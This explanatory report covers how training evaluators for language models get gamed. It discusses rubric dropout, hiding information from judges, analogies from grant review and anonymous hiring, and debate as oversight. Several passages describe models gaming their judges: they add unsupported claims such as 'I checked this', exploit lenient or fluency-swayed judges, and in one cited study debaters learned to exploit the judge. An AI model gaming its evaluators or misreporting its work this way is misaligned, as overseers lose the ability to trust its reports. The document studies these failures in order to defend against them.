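The mathematics helps explain why the decline continued. Dropout favors the same answers as the full rubric, on average over many random draws and before GRPO rescales the scores within each group. But it adds noise, which is greatest when an answer's lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The researchers suggest that the noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than general improvement, but they call this an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

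The condition for masking suggests another reason. Dropout changes the criteria but not the judge, so if vague wording leads the judge to give credit too easily on every criterion, such wording earns points whichever criteria remain. In medicine, late in training, the training judge's scores were about 38 points above the reference scores with 50% dropout, compared with 40 without it.

A developer who has a reference score would therefore gain more by stopping training early than by using dropout. In science, the ordinary model's peak was about 10 points above the dropout model's late average. Dropout is more useful when the reference score takes too many resources to compute often, or when the developer has to continue training because the model is still improving at other tasks.

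## What is lost when evaluators are told less

Many of the remedies in earlier sections withhold information from evaluators or forbid them to weigh it. A rubric gives no points for qualities outside its criteria, and blinding hides the user's opinion or the model's remarks about its own answer. Some of that information would have helped evaluators tell good answers from bad ones.

A remedy's information loss is how much less accurate the evaluator becomes on honest outputs because it may no longer see or weigh some information. Honest outputs are those nobody has optimized to please this evaluator. If a judge is right about 85% of them when it reads the model's explanations and 80% when it doesn't, hiding the explanations causes an information loss of five percentage points. In Powell's model, the equivalent is how much worse a budget headquarters sets when it closes its door and hears less.

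### Grant reviewers who know the field

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds medical research largely on the advice of committees of working scientists. A reviewer who works on the same questions as an applicant can judge the proposal better than an outsider, but may also want their field to get the money. NIH rules exclude an applicant's coauthors and colleagues, but not people who merely do similar research.

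*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured both effects. An earlier working paper, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013), describes the method in detail. It covers almost 100,000 applications and treats a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who have more influence than temporary ones.

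Li also needed to know how good the rejected proposals were. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished the research, and they tend to publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li could therefore count later citations for both funded and unfunded projects.

In the working paper, one more permanent reviewer close to the applicant raised the chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase of a quarter of a standard deviation in quality. But funding decisions responded over 50% more strongly to quality when the committee included such a reviewer. When Li simulated decisions that ignored these relationships, the funded projects produced 2–3% fewer citations and publications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), a summary of the published version, puts the loss at around 3%.

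Although the reviewers were biased, excluding them would have made the decisions slightly worse. The published abstract says only that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The simulation also holds the applications fixed, but researchers who expect a committee to be biased against their field may put less effort into their research and their applications, as Li points out in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013).

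### Résumés without names

Taking away one piece of information can also change how an evaluator reads the rest. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) studied a French program meant to protect minority candidates from discrimination. The public employment service randomly chose which job postings received résumés without names, addresses, photographs, ages or family details. Firms with more than 50 employees could volunteer, and 62% of those invited did.

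*Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by the randomized-trial network J-PAL, reports that minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than other candidates to get an interview when résumés were ordinary and 13 points less likely when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring was also 3.7 points wider with anonymous résumés.

One reason was that the firms that volunteered already treated minority candidates more favorably than other firms did. These employers had also made allowances for interrupted work histories when they knew a candidate belonged to a minority. Without the name and address, they could no longer do this.

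These figures record who got interviews and jobs, so they don't show whether employers became worse at picking good workers. A pilot by the city of Helsinki comes closer to measuring that. *Anatomy of An Anonymous Hiring Pilot*, by Kanninen and Kiviholma, found that anonymous hiring helped applicants with foreign names and had no effect on wages or on how long people stayed. By those two rough measures, the city picked workers as well without names as with them. IZA World of Labor's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of trials in several countries, also treats the French result as an exception and concludes that the effect of anonymity depends on how employers used the information before.

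The same thing can happen in training. Suppose a model writes, "The attached file wouldn't open, so I've worked from your description." If a filter deletes this sentence because it comments on the model's own work, the evaluator may blame the missing details on carelessness.

### What a claim is worth before and after training

Neither Li's simulation nor the French experiment measured how applicants would adapt if evaluators permanently saw less. In training, the model adapts to the evaluator over thousands of scored answers, which can completely change the value of a piece of information.

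Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 600 right. It adds "I checked this" to 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones, so the claim appears on 480 correct answers and 120 wrong ones. Then 80% of the answers with the claim are right (480 of 600), compared with 30% of those without it (120 of 400).

An evaluator with no other information does best by accepting the answers that contain the claim and rejecting the rest. It then correctly accepts 480 answers and correctly rejects 280, for an accuracy of 76%. If developers hide the claim, the evaluator does best by accepting every answer, which gives an accuracy of 60%. Losing the information in the claim therefore lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points.

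But if an answer's score is its estimated chance of being right, adding these three words raises the score from 0.3 to 0.8. Training will make the claim more common on both wrong and correct answers. The table shows this process, assuming the model gets no better at the questions.

| Stage of training | Correct answers with the claim | Wrong answers with the claim | Chance that an answer with the claim is right | Accuracy, claim visible | Accuracy, claim hidden |
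|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 30% | 80% | 76% | 60% |
| Partway | 90% | 60% | 69% | 70% | 60% |
| After | 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Once every answer has the claim, it carries no information, so hiding it loses nothing. But an evaluator that hasn't adjusted still gives each answer an 80% chance of being right. Accuracy doesn't reveal this mistake, because the evaluator accepts every answer whether it believes 80% or 60%, but the Brier score does. With the claim visible, the average Brier score (lower is better) rises from 0.18 before training to 0.28 afterwards, while an evaluator that never sees the claim gets 0.24 throughout. Hiding the claim therefore makes the evaluator's estimates worse before training and better afterwards.

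Retraining the evaluator would bring the penalty back down to 0.24, but it can't restore the 16 points of accuracy, because the claim no longer distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

It is pessimistic to assume that the model gets no better. If a model writes "I checked this" more often when it has checked, rewarding the claim will also reward some checking. In the training runs by Wang, Shi and colleagues, however, claims of success became more common without the work to support them.

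### Evidence that is harder to fake

Now suppose the model supports its answers with passages from a source document, and a program confirms that each passage appears there. At first, 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones have such a passage, because a real passage can mislead when taken out of context. Hiding the passages would lose the same 16 points as before.

Training then rewards the model for finding more passages. Suppose it finds one for every correct answer but for only 40% of the wrong ones, because nothing in the document seems to support the rest. An evaluator that accepts only supported answers now accepts all 600 correct answers and rejects 240 of the 400 wrong ones, so it is right 84% of the time. Hiding the passages would now lower its accuracy by 24 points. These invented numbers illustrate how training can make one signal worthless and another more useful.

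How well a signal keeps its value depends on how much harder it is to produce for a wrong answer than for a correct one. The analyst's certificates take months of effort, but the head of department learns very little from them if a weak candidate can collect them as easily as a strong one. The NIH reviewers' knowledge of their field should keep its value better, because applicants can't easily create or change it.

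*WeaveBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers, shows how developers can build a judge around evidence of this kind. The judge assumes by default that the agent failed, and it may credit only what it has observed itself. It must cite the part of a file, the image or the step that supports each score. An agent that did a lot of work but produced nothing usable scores near the bottom, whatever it reports about its efforts.

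### Explanations from one side

An explanation falls between a bare claim and a confirmed quotation. The evaluator can check some of the steps, but only if it knows enough about the subject.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak model judges often overrated wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Stronger judges used the reasoning more selectively, but misleading reasoning could still fool them if it was well written. According to the paper, checking the reasoning is usually harder than checking the final answer, because the judge has to verify every step. A judge that can't tell whether the answer is right is therefore unlikely to get reliable help from the reasoning.

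Cai and colleagues tested judges on questions about images and found that explanations made most of the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Those judges would therefore have lost little accuracy if the explanations had been hidden. Text that looked like an explanation but had no content made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer, and mismatched explanations made all 14 much less willing, so the judges weren't responding merely to the presence of extra text.

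This greater willingness to accept answers, like a judge's preference for its own model family, does little harm in training if it raises the score of every answer to a prompt equally. But if only some answers have a plausible explanation, those answers gain an advantage they may not deserve.

People have similar trouble with subjects they know little about. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models argued for true and false positions. False positions were as persuasive as true ones to people who weren't confident in their own view. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to talk out of it, but only 21% of initial answers came with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

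### Arguments from both sides

Developers can respond to one-sided arguments by telling the evaluator more instead of less. In debate, a method that dates from 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science fiction stories that the debaters, but not the judges, could read. A tool marked which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story. For comparison, the judges also questioned a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time and had the same quotation tool.

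| What the judge had | Model judges' accuracy | Human judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two possible answers | 48% | 60% |
| A single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

A single adviser helped the model judges very little, even when the quotations were confirmed to be real. An adviser can choose real passages that favor the wrong answer, and nobody points out the passages that contradict it.

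Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive, mainly by generating several and keeping the one that a model rated most likely to persuade the judge. The judge became less accurate as single advisers grew more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters did, because the debater with the correct answer gained more than its opponent. Optimization thus made one-sided arguments less useful to the judge, as it did "I checked this" in the calculation, and made opposing arguments more useful. Choosing among finished arguments is much milder optimization than a long training run, so this result may not hold throughout training.

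The hidden story also gave the debaters facts that the judge lacked. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters and the judge had the same information. In the paper's own experiments, debaters had no hidden text and argued about scientific and technological developments that few people know well.

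Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate is less impressive than it looks because there were only two options. Guessing would have been right half the time, so a debate that merely left people unsure would also have raised accuracy from 41.3% toward 50%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

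Weak judges may do better with a format other than debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together, step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to check an agreed chain of steps than to choose between two sophisticated arguments.

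For training, the important comparison is between the scores each method produces. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate with a single adviser and with judging the answer alone, when a stronger model wrote the answer. It finds that debate helps, but it also cites a study of four oversight games in which every method became less successful as the overseen model grew stronger. The evidence from training is recent and mixed. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 study in which training with debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary AI feedback, and another in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

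### Deciding item by item

Whether to hide something depends on the item, the evaluator and the stage of training, so developers have to measure it. They can test one item at a time, such as a claim of completion, a confidence score or an explanation:

1. Collect answers from the model before training, along with reliable verdicts on whether each answer is right.
2. Have the evaluator grade every answer twice, with the item and without it. The difference in accuracy is the information cost of hiding it.
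3. Train a copy of the model with the item visible, then repeat the comparison on the new answers.
4. Train another copy with the item hidden, and compare the two copies' reference scores.

For the examples above, the second and third steps would give these results:

| Item | Accuracy gained by showing it, before training | After training | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I checked this" | 16 points | 0 points | Hide it |
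| A passage that a program has confirmed | 16 points | 24 points | Show it |

A developer who stopped after the second step would treat these two items alike. The third step can also mislead a developer who takes it too early. Partway through training, "I checked this" still added 10 points of accuracy, though it would eventually add none. The fourth step matters most when the item keeps some of its value, because the reference scores reflect both the information lost and the influence prevented by hiding the item.

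Because training two copies takes a lot of computing, developers can first have the untrained model write many answers to each question, keep the ones the evaluator scores highest, and repeat the comparison on those. This test will miss tricks that the model rarely produces before training, so an item that passes still needs checking later.

In a full run, developers can follow the method of *Rubric Dropout*, which grades the model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. Growth in the gap between the two scores matters more than its size, since a training judge that is always five points too generous produces a constant gap. A widening gap suggests that the model is learning to score well with that judge in particular. If the gap widens when an item is visible and stays constant when it is hidden, the item is probably part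 of the cause.

Developers should also test related items together, because hiding one can change how an evaluator reads another. French employers read a gap in a work history differently when the applicant's name was hidden, and a judge may likewise read a short answer differently when it can't see that the file wouldn't open.

The verdicts in the first step have to come from a source that the item can't influence, such as a stored answer or an expert who checks the facts independently. If the reference evaluator also believes the claim "I checked this", the claim will seem to improve the training judge's accuracy because both make the same mistake.
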